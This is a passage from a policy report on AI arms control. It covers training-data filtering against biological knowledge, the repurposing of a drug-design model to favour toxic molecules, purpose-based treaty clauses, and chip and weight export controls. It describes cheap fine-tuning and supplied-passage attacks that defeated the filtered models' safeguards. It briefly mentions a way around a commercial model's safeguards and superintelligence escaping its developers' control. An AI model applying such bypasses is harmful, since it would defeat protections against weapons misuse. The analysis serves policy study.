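If fine-tuning mostly gives access to what a model already knows, a developer could make conversion harder by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. An automatic filter removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, and another model was trained on the unfiltered data for comparison. The strictest version of the filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage.

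The researchers measured knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, or 0.055% of the amount used in the original training. Earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models still resisted it after 10,000 steps.

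This is a large improvement over earlier methods, but the attack cost only roughly $100 (about 17 hours on two chips, at $3 per chip-hour). A state could spend thousands of times as much, and the experiment does not show whether the barrier would hold against such an attack.

The researchers also got around the filtering more easily by including a passage containing the answer with each question, and the filtered models then answered well. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. A weapons laboratory could supply passages from its own documents.

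Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the biology data in several of gpt-oss's training sets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found similar performance in biology. Halving the data still leaves a model many chances to learn the same facts, whereas the filter in *Deep Ignorance* was meant to remove the whole subject.

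Leaving data out works even less well for models that predict the properties of molecules. Unlike a language model, which cannot easily guess a missing fact, a chemistry model is built to estimate values it has never seen. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) found that such models could still predict values in the omitted region by extrapolating from the remaining data. Adding random errors to the sensitive data worked better. Their tests used artificial data and measurements of how readily molecules dissolve in fats, so the result may not carry over to toxicity.

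Campbell and colleagues aim to stop individuals and small groups, and they accept that states may be able to rebuild the missing data and models. Filtering has a similar limit in a treaty, because a state that pre-trains its own model can skip it. Filtering could still be useful if every available model were filtered and giving a model the missing documents were not enough to make up for the filtering. A state might then have to pre-train a new model, which inspectors are much more likely to detect than a few days of fine-tuning.

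### From a toxic molecule to a weapon

The best-known demonstration of how easily a civilian model can be converted used a much older kind of model. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins describes how he and his colleagues took their company's commercial model, which proposed new medicines and normally avoided toxic ones, and changed it to favor toxicity. They did this for a talk at a Swiss conference on threats to the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

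In less than six hours on the company's own server, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' chosen threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents absent from the training data, and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than known agents. The researchers published the result in 2022 as a warning and withheld details of the method.

Redirecting a design tool cost very little in their experiment. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) estimated that others could do the same in a few hours with about $100 of cloud computing. But the toxicity figures were predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, points out that nobody made or tested the molecules.

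Toxicity is also only one of the properties a weapon needs. Von Csefalvay argues that a designer has to consider whether anyone can manufacture a compound at reasonable cost and whether it remains stable enough to use. Many promising medicines fail for comparable reasons. He adds that existing agents are already lethal enough, so a new one would offer an attacker little. This is a good objection to treating 40,000 molecules as 40,000 weapons, but it is less reassuring about AI that helps with manufacture, which the 2022 model did not do.

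The remaining work requires people and equipment. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024), the weapons specialist Margaret Kosal says making and safely handling a toxic compound takes sophisticated chemistry, engineering and materials. This is hard for known chemicals and harder for new ones, whose properties nobody has studied. Campbell and colleagues describe a chain of steps from intention to harm, including design, manufacture, testing and deployment, and an attacker has to complete every one. Some groups have done so without AI, including the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

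AI may be making these later steps easier too. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, says that specialised equipment, regulated chemicals and practical skill still limit misuse, but that general models are gradually overcoming such barriers. For example, they can help with troubleshooting and with know-how that chemists usually acquire in a laboratory, though they cannot supply the chemicals or the laboratory.

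### Connecting a model to a weapon

How much integration a model needs depends on what it has to control. Hickey mentions two commercial systems, Donovan and AIP, that were being tested in 2024 for battlefield assessment and planning. They produce information for a person to read, so they need access to military data but no new weapon. A ministry could test such a model on old reports whose outcomes it already knows.

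A model that steers a drone has to interpret the drone's sensor data, respond in time and run on chips the aircraft can carry. It also has to keep working when an enemy jams its signals or hides the target. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) warns that nobody can predict how civilian AI will perform in combat, where it may fail in unexpected ways or introduce weaknesses that an enemy can attack. Armed forces can reduce that uncertainty through trials, but trials take time and other states may see them.

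War can shorten the process. The same article describes how Ukraine used AI to examine drone footage and track Russian troops, and how both civilian and military users adapted ordinary technology with few changes. An army under attack may accept a system that fails often, especially if each drone is cheap. The cost of testing therefore depends partly on how much unreliability an army chooses to tolerate.

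### Which conversions outsiders can see

A state that already has a capable civilian model can use it for military planning, analysis, software or design at almost no extra cost. Conversion becomes more expensive and easier to see when the state has to build, buy or test physical things.

| Intended use | Main cost once a capable model exists | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and intelligence analysis | Access to military documents | Contracts or purchases of servers |
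| Cyber operations | Removing safeguards, then testing | Attacks on other states' networks |
| Designing toxic molecules | A few hours of computation | Almost nothing |
| Making a chemical weapon | Chemists, materials, equipment and testing | Purchases, laboratories and trials |
| Steering a drone or missile | Sensor data, hardware and field trials | Factories, test ranges and the weapon itself |

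Converting a civilian model for military use sometimes leaves purchasing records, even when it costs little. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the records they found. In October 2024 the Chinese military wanted GLM, a family of models from the company Zhipu, for an office network where staff could adapt it. In January 2026 it wanted servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In July it requested DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, in a notice that listed "intelligent attack" as one of the functions.

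These notices list the model, the buyer and part of the purpose, which is more than an inspector could learn from the weights. They also show that a model's name is weak evidence by itself. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track.

The notices record what the military wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. Much of the other evidence was also published voluntarily. ChatBIT's developers described it in a paper, and the reports on distillation relied on papers and patents. In 2024 and 2026, these researchers had no need to hide such work from treaty inspectors. If an agreement prohibited this work, a state could stop publishing it and buy its servers through a civilian company. The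 fine-tuning would still take only a few chips and a few days.

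## Prohibitions that depend on purpose

A cap on chips or training runs would not cover a few days of fine-tuning on a few chips. A rule about purpose would still forbid it, because it applies to work of any size. The biological and chemical weapons treaties both depend on such a rule, the general purpose criterion, and apply to industries full of dual-use materials.

### What the two treaties forbid

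The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has 185 member states. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, Article I forbids members to develop, make, store or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article doesn't name specific microbes, so if a hospital laboratory and a weapons laboratory both grow anthrax, the legal difference is whether a peaceful purpose justifies the type and amount.

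The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, is more explicit about intent. Article II.1(a) counts every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. Article II.9 permits industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work; protection against toxic chemicals; law enforcement, including riot control; and military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare. An army may therefore use toxic rocket fuel, because the rocket does not depend on the fuel's toxicity to work.

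The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors judge part of a holder's intent from physical evidence. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in some inks and a raw material for mustard gas. If an ink factory needs 20 tonnes a year and an inspector finds 300, the inspector does not have to prove what the owner is thinking, because a 15-year supply does not fit with making ink. The owner may have an innocent explanation, such as a planned expansion, but then there should be building plans and new customers. The type of chemical can also be evidence of intent, since a water company has a use for chlorine but none for sarin.

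A mismatch is strong evidence of a violation, but an owner whose factory holds exactly 20 tonnes could still be setting a little aside for a weapon, so a good fit is only weak evidence of compliance. In a few places the negotiators set a numerical limit instead of relying on judgement. For example, some chemicals are useful in weapons but have no permitted use above one tonne a year. Equipment for making such a chemical counts as a weapons production facility unless its capacity is below one tonne.

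### Why the rule covers weapons nobody has invented

The chemical treaty defines a toxic chemical by what it does to living things, regardless of its origin or how it is made. The treaty's lists, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look and do not limit the ban, a point people often miss. Brown and Friedman's *A Cyber Warfare Convention* describes the treaty as having a defined list of banned substances and concludes that newer Soviet poisons fell outside it. Those poisons were not on the lists, so they were not subject to routine inspection, but making them as weapons was always a violation. An OPCW poster by Hotchkiss and Clapham, *Transdisciplinary developments in science and technology present new opportunities and challenges*, states that any chemical intended for weapons purposes is a chemical weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it.

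The same reasoning applies to chemicals designed by AI. Anyone who made one of the 40,000 molecules from the 2022 drug-design experiment to poison people would have a chemical weapon as soon as they made it. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a group of its scientific advisers expects AI to help the organisation anticipate dangerous chemicals that the schedules miss, but warns that the same tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design them. The group also warns that automated laboratories could change the traditional signs of a weapons programme, which would weaken the evidence of a violation without changing the prohibition.

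Both treaties forbid developing these weapons as well as making them. A defence ministry that uses a language model to design a nerve agent therefore already breaks the law, even without an AI treaty. A new rule based on purpose would matter mainly for other harms and for the models themselves.

### An AI clause on the same pattern

An equivalent rule for AI might read:

> No party shall develop, train, adapt, hold, transfer or run any AI system, regardless of who made it or how, except for permitted purposes. The type of system and the scale of its training and use must be consistent with those purposes. Permitted purposes are commercial, scientific, medical and other peaceful purposes; protection against attack; and military purposes that do not involve weapons of mass destruction or disabling services that civilians depend on.

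The chemical rule applies only to toxic chemicals and their ingredients, so it doesn't cover most of what a factory holds. Software has no property like toxicity that would narrow the clause in the same way, so as written it covers the weather service's forecasts. The drafters could limit it to systems that give real help towards a forbidden end, but someone would then have to test for that, and the most capable general models would probably all qualify.

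An army's logistics model is the easiest case. It schedules lorries, fuel and spare parts, and the clause permits it for much the same reason that the chemical treaty permits toxic rocket fuel. Using the model to move nerve agent to the front would be a violation, but the nerve agent itself would be a more serious violation and easier to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by contrast, defines military AI systems as those that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. Inspectors could apply that definition more easily than a test of purpose, but a ban based on it would prohibit the scheduling software along with the weapons.

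A protein-design model proposes molecules with a desired shape or function. One laboratory may want an enzyme for washing powder and another a toxin that survives heat, and both can use the same type of model. The evidence of purpose is what the staff asked for and what they made afterwards. Once they make the toxin, the biological treaty applies. The AI clause would matter before then, when the only trace may be a file containing a protein sequence a few hundred letters long. Even laboratory work does not always reveal the purpose. Brown and Friedman point out that vaccine makers usually grow a dangerous microbe, weaken it and produce it in large amounts, and that a weapons programme can use the same methods and equipment.

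A cyber-defence agent attacks its owner's network to find weaknesses and then repairs them. The same agent becomes a weapon if its operator directs it at someone else's network. Tsagourias and Biggio (2022), in *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons*, describe malicious software as having a part that spreads, a part that exploits a weakness and a payload that carries out the task. They reason that if the payload makes software a weapon, arms control should concentrate on payloads. This might have worked for Stuxnet, the program that wrecked uranium enrichment equipment in Iran. Stuxnet looked for a particular kind of industrial control software and deactivated itself if it found none, so anyone who read the code could work out what it was for. An AI agent does not have to carry a payload, because it can write one after its operator names a target. In that case, the purpose appears only in the operator's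 instructions.

A general model could do all three jobs. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that such models can give detailed instructions for obtaining and constructing pathogens and toxins. If inspectors judge a model by its main uses, it passes even if it is also used for weapons work. If they judge it by the worst thing it could do, every leading chatbot fails. The remaining option is to judge each use separately, as the chemical treaty does. A country may keep chlorine for its waterworks, but it breaks the treaty if it puts chlorine into shells. Those two supplies of chlorine are physically separate, whereas one copy of a model can draft a hospital letter and a weapon design within the same minute.

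### What would count as a quantity

Quantity is useful evidence in chemistry because chemicals are bulky and people use them up. Attacking more people usually takes more of a chemical, and an inspector can estimate how much a factory needs for its ordinary business. None of this is true of a model's weights. At two bytes each, the 13 billion weights of the model behind ChatBIT take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Running the model does not use it up, and a second copy costs almost nothing, so an inspector could not judge whether a ministry's purposes are peaceful by counting its copies.

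Computing power is the most plausible substitute. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, doubts that the chemical and biological agreements can assess a technology as general as advanced AI, and suggests a framework that looks for risky accumulations of computing resources instead. Such a framework could also support a purpose rule. For example, the defence ministry that rents racks in the shared data centre says it uses them to predict equipment failures. If it has 5,000 vehicles and each produces 10,000 tokens of maintenance records a day, it has 50 million tokens a day to process. A chip that reads 1,000 tokens a second can process about 86 million a day, so one chip could do the declared work. If the ministry rents 4,000 chips, it would need to explain why.

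That test would catch a large effort behind a modest cover story, such as thousands of hacking agents running day and night. It would miss the drug-design experiment and most similar conversions that need few resources. The ministry could also choose a cover story that calls for more computing. Few civilian uses of AI have a natural limit, because a firm can always run a larger model or let it reason for longer, so an inspector has no benchmark like the ink factory's 20 tonnes.

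Quantity is not always decisive in the older treaties either. Hotchkiss and Clapham note that many toxins from living things are at least as poisonous as nerve agents, and microbes multiply by themselves. The biological treaty still refers to quantities, but inspectors of a small laboratory would have to rely more on the type of agent and what the staff do with it. For AI, the closest equivalent to the type of agent is the training data, which indicates a system's purpose in some cases but is ambiguous in others, as with the drug company's toxicity measurements.

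### The argument that purpose rules fail for AI

Critics have a fairly strong argument that prohibitions based on purpose would restrain only honest states. Nobody can observe a purpose, and it can change after inspectors leave. One model can also serve many purposes, and in practice each state judges its own purposes.

Cyber weapons offer good support for the claim that inspectors cannot observe purpose. Brown and Friedman argue that inspectors who walked unannounced through an offensive cyber centre would see something very like a software company, and could not tell it from a defensive command post. The reply is that inspectors can infer purpose from evidence, as courts do when they convict people on evidence of intent. Contracts, fine-tuning data and query logs can all provide evidence of what an organisation is doing, and a mismatch between its declared purpose and its computing can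 prompt an investigation. But inspectors may not get access to this evidence. Tsagourias and Biggio note that inspecting a state's networks may expose sensitive information, and that inspection becomes less effective if the state protects itself with encryption. Inspectors therefore cannot see purpose directly, and how much they can infer depends on what the treaty lets them examine.

A state that turns a peaceful stock to hostile use is in breach from that moment, because the biological treaty covers keeping an agent as well as making it, and the chemical definition depends on what the holder intends now. The practical problem remains, and it is worse for AI. A chemical has to be put into shells or sprayers, with equipment that inspectors may recognise, while a model may need only new instructions. The model may also change hands. Tsagourias and Biggio report that part of Stuxnet's source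 code became freely available online after its discovery. Each new holder's purpose would count under the clause, but the original developer could truthfully say that its own purpose was different.

A rule that prohibits certain purposes does not have to ban models, so it can avoid the objection that one model has many purposes. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* distinguishes the effects of a tool from the purpose of its user. A gun is designed to harm, yet a police officer may use one for a good end. The law can punish a shooting without banning police guns, and it could treat models the same way. The drawback is that the capability remains available to the next user.

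Self-judgement is the most damaging objection, because it would remain even if the evidence were good. The biological treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where five permanent members have a veto. The chemical treaty has inspectors and lets members demand surprise inspections of each other, but no state had ever done so when Brown and Friedman wrote. They say this is because evidence is hard to collect and states fear becoming the next target. A defender of purpose rules can answer that the accused state does not have the only say, because other governments may dispute whether a quantity is "consistent" with a purpose. States can also refuse to accept findings under any arms treaty. Still, a government can make excuses more easily in a dispute about what 4,000 chips are for than in one about whether they exist.

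### What a rule can do without inspectors

Even if all four objections are right, it follows only that outsiders could not reliably verify the ban. Brown and Friedman counted the states that possessed chemical or biological weapons between 1945 and 2000 and found that the number fell most just after the treaties opened for signature. They conclude that states will sign a treaty nobody can verify, and that verification may not be the main reason they comply.

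Brown and Friedman think governments gave up biological and chemical weapons mainly because they saw little military use in them. President Nixon ordered the destruction of American biological weapons in 1969, three years before there was a treaty to sign, and some states gave up chemical weapons after the biological treaty opened, though it did not require them to. Brown and Friedman consider cyber weapons very useful, so they expect no similar agreement on them. AI is at least as useful. A rule based on purpose would be most likely to succeed against purposes that governments have little interest in, such as helping terrorists make a pathogen, and least likely against the pursuit of ordinary military advantage.

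A treaty rule also affects people within each member state. Article IV of the biological treaty requires each member to take any national measures needed to prevent violations on its territory. Many states have met the corresponding duty under the chemical treaty by copying its wording into national law. The Indian and Kiribati statutes, available on Indian Kanoon and PacLII respectively, both define chemical weapons by intended purpose and by "types and quantities". Police can then use search warrants, witnesses and seized computers, which is far more than a foreign inspector gets. An AI clause copied into national law could reach an engineer who fine-tunes a model for a weapons cult. It would be less effective against the same engineer working for the defence ministry, because the state would have to prosecute its own programme.

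Officials do sometimes have to apply such rules to their own side. Article 36 of an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful in its normal and expected use. Tsagourias and Biggio think this covers cyber weapons, which they define partly by what people design or intend them to do. A ban on certain AI purposes would give the reviewing lawyers a reason to refuse approval and an uneasy employee a rule to cite. Yet Tsagourias and Biggio call the reviews a weak form of regulation. Not all states carry them out, and governments do not publish the reports.

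### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the best-known law that classifies AI partly by purpose. It bans a short list of practices in Article 5 and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, which it identifies largely by their intended purpose. Intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Regulators can therefore assess purpose from written evidence, but the provider writes most of it.

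General models fit this scheme badly because their providers don't intend any particular use. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, compared regulating them this way to forcing a square peg into a round hole. The final Act kept purpose-based rules for specialised systems but added separate duties for general models. It presumes that a general model carries the most serious risks if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

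The ban in Article 5(1)(a) can apply without proof of intent. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, it forbids manipulative systems "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in ways that do significant harm, so a regulator who can show the effect does not need to show the objective. Intent can still matter, because the ban covers techniques that are subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully" manipulative. The German regulator's guide, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, also stresses that the conditions are cumulative, so a case fails if any one is missing.

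An "objective or effect" test suits harms that regulators can observe on a small scale and then stop. It would help much less with weapons. Once a pathogen or an attack on a power grid has had its effect, the treaty has already failed. If no effect has occurred, the inspector still has to prove the objective.

A newer ban comes closer to solving the problem of general-purpose models. An amendment published in July 2026 adds to Article 5 a prohibition, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or material showing child abuse. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to make such material, or if its design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate technical measures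 to prevent it. A business or public body that uses the system breaks the rule only if it does so specifically to make such material. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, notes that the ban applies to providers of general-purpose systems as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps.

An arms agreement could borrow this division. Users would be responsible for their purpose in using a model, and developers for foreseeable weapons uses that they failed to guard against, even if they never intended them. This would be harder to apply to models with public weights, because negotiators would have to decide whether safeguards that fine-tuning can easily remove are adequate.

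Civil society groups supported the aim of the new ban but disagreed about the process behind it. AlgorithmWatch (2026) strongly backed adding sexual deepfakes to Article 5, partly because existing rules mostly covered the spread of such content. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained that lawmakers had rushed the prohibitions and bypassed the Act's procedure for revising the list.

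Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public or private organisations. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The word "exclusively" makes this another purpose test. If a company sells the same navigation model to farmers and to an army, the Act still covers the model, but a version made only for the army is exempt. In the weapons treaties, a hostile military purpose brings an item under the prohibition, whereas in the Act an exclusively military purpose exempts a system, even from the bans in Article 5. Drafters of an arms agreement could borrow the Act's wording, but the Act provides no experience of applying it to a defence ministry.

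### Who has proposed a purpose rule for AI

Explicit proposals for an AI version of the criterion are rare. In 2020 the American outlet Mind Matters published a call for an international ban on using AI to cause harm intentionally and directly, modelled on the ban on chemical weapons. As worded, this would outlaw the guidance software in an ordinary missile, so no major military power is likely to accept it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues more carefully that states should regulate military AI by its intended use and foreseeable effects rather than by the hardware used to train it. It notes that the law of war already treats a virus or a piece of code as a weapon because of what it does, and argues that rules based on computing power burden harmless systems and miss weapons that need little of it. The point about such weapons is fair, but the law of war mainly governs how people fight, and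 a peacetime inspector would still need a way to establish intended use.

The idea is older in cyber policy. *Cyber Weapons Convention (2010)* recommended the chemical treaty as a model for a cyber agreement. CFR's *The Relationship Between the Biological Weapons Convention and Cybersecurity* reported that people often see the biological treaty as a model too, because it is meant to advance science while preventing its hostile use. Brown and Friedman examined the analogy at length and rejected it.

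Specialists in chemical weapons have been cautious about extending their own rule to AI. In *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, Ghionis (2025) told the treaty's members that AI could affect the planning, storage, targeting and release of chemical weapons as well as their design. He added that it could blur the line between permitted and prohibited activities, but he asked for workshops and research rather than a new criterion. The OPCW's advisers likewise recommended watching the technology and developing indicators of misuse. These specialists may see little need for a second rule about the software because the treaty already forbids chemical weapons however people make them.

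Dodge and Hochberg reject all AI arms control, so they would also reject a purpose clause. People who want stricter controls object to such clauses for a different reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting development before it reaches AI far more capable than people, mainly because such a system might escape its developers' control. On that view, the danger does not depend on the developer's intentions. A company could build the system to cure diseases, comply fully with a purpose clause, and still cause the disaster that the halt is meant to prevent.

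## Control lists for chips, models and weights

A control list names items or sets technical thresholds, and its restrictions cover anything that matches an entry, whatever the developer intends. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses lists alongside its purpose rule, and the American and Chinese governments have both drawn up lists for AI exports.

### What the chemical schedules require

A chemical's place on the treaty's three schedules depends on how useful it is for weapons and how much of it civilian industry needs.

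| Schedule | What belongs on it | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents and their closest ingredients, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, ricin | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection; exports only to other members |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in bulk | Thiodiglycol | Declarations above a threshold, which is one tonne for most ingredients; routine inspections above ten times that; no exports to non-members |
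| 3 | Past weapons and weapon ingredients that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declarations for sites making over 30 tonnes a year; routine inspections above 200 tonnes; exports to non-members only with an end-use certificate |

The ink factory that needs 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is therefore well above both Schedule 2 thresholds. Its government has to declare the factory, and inspectors may visit even if they don't suspect the owner of wrongdoing.

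None of the schedules is an outright ban. A defence laboratory may hold a little sarin to test gas masks.

### Novichok and chlorine

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the last decades of the Cold War. A Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992 and published chemical structures in 2008, but the agents stayed off the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. In March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter. A local woman later died after handling a discarded bottle of the agent. The treaty's members agreed to list two families of Novichok in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

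Even then the list was incomplete. Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW, which implements the treaty, found that the agent was structurally similar to the new entries but was not itself on the schedules. Lists tend to be late because somebody has to discover a danger, describe it precisely and persuade other governments to act. Governments may also hesitate because weapon-makers can learn from an entry which structures work.

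Chlorine has the opposite problem, because its use as a weapon has been well known since the First World War. Industry makes tens of millions of tonnes a year for uses such as plastics and water treatment, and the negotiators left it off all three schedules. The treaty also requires declarations from large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, but chlorine is an element, so this requirement doesn't cover it. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The attack violated the treaty, but routine declarations and inspections had never covered chlorine.

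AI control lists face two problems. New training methods can make a threshold obsolete, and the items most useful to a weapons programme include chips and general-purpose models that ordinary companies also buy.

### American limits on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its main threshold, which dates from 2023, uses a score called total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

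990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Chips designed for data centres need a licence if they score 4,800 or more. Anyone with the data sheet can calculate the score, which doesn't depend on the buyer's plans.

Nvidia designed chips for China to stay within these limits. The 2022 rule also tested how fast chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. The 2023 revision dropped that test and added one for performance per square millimetre, partly to stop exporters from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370, just below a second threshold of 2,400. But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a language model, so the H20 was much better at inference than its TPP suggested.

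Exporters may still sell a chip that scores above the threshold if they get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, changed its licensing policy for certain chips going to China and Macau in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had presumed they would refuse these licences, but from January they considered each case. The H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, scores more than three times the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that selling it to China gives the country high-end chips it would not otherwise have and makes enforcement harder.

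Factories also make chips to other companies' designs and may not know what a new design is for. A January 2025 rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), was meant to give factories "objective, bright-line rules" for spotting risky orders. It requires them to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless specified evidence shows otherwise. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a November 2026 rule reduced the ways to overcome that presumption. A treaty could apply a similar presumption to ambiguous items, so that the holder has to explain them, rather than the inspector having to prove a violation.

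### The control on weights that nobody enforced

Model weights, unlike chips, can cross a border as a file. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the export of both through the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the rule aimed to keep advanced models from malicious actors while letting trustworthy foreign organisations use them. It added a control-list entry for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

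The entry excluded published weights, since requiring a licence cannot retrieve a file that anyone may download. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published ones, so whenever a company anywhere released a stronger open-weight model, fewer closed models would need a licence.

The control was never tested in practice, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the bureau told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The November 2026 rule then removed the entry for weights.

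Enforcement would have been difficult. An inspector can count the numbers in a weight file, but would need the training records to learn how long the developer trained the model. Customs officers also cannot stop an encrypted file at a port. The government could still punish a company that sent weights abroad without a licence, which would give large American companies a reason to guard them, but this would do less to deter thieves, who are already breaking the law.

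### Two models withdrawn by letter

The entry for weights was still unenforced in June 2026, when the government restricted two American models by letter instead. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, requiring a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including the company's own employees.

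Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, including American customers. An online service often does not know its customers' nationalities, and a foreign person may well live in the United States. Rasser writes that public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days, while other accounts say the models came back on 1 July.

Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about it. The letter arrived after about a day of hurried discussions. According to Anthropic, it gave no specific details of the security concern.

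It was also unclear whether the government had the power to do this. Export law applies to exports, and someone who types a question into a hosted model does not receive the software. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another Wiley alert, explains that the bureau's own earlier opinions found no export when foreigners used software on an American server without being able to download it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority.

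When its lists have no suitable entry, a government may send a letter instead, as happened here. The letter took about a day, whereas the Novichok entries took effect more than two years after the Salisbury attack. But a published threshold would have let Anthropic know in advance which models needed a licence, and let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic's competitors the same way. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of advanced models under a standard process, with emergency powers that stop short of a complete shutdown. Such an agency could act faster than a government can update a list, while still having to give reasons.

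### Renting chips from abroad

The chip controls had a large gap because a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could legally rent one in another country. The bureau had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. In August, when the chip controls were almost four years old, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the bureau was mapping such rentals after Kimi K3, a Chinese model, exposed the gap.

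The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to supply "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. This is an end-use control because it depends on who will use the chips and for what.

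"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the data centre with four tenants, 760 chips can do just under 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is about a tenth of the amount that would have brought a model under the January 2025 control, but it is enough for nearly 10,000 fine-tuning runs like the defence ministry's, so the threshold does little to prevent conversion.

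The bureau anticipated some evasion. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if they are networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The control also applies when a data centre's operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already did so above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and run a separate experiment with each, though it would struggle to train one large model across them.

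The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them. Two identical data centres in Malaysia can therefore face different rules if only one is American-owned.

The rule's vocabulary could confuse readers of AI treaties. Following a presidential order, American rules now say "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to say artificial intelligence, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip. Proposals to halt superintelligence use the word to mean AI far more capable than people. A negotiator who copied the American term into such a treaty could restrict ordinary AI, such as weather forecasting systems.

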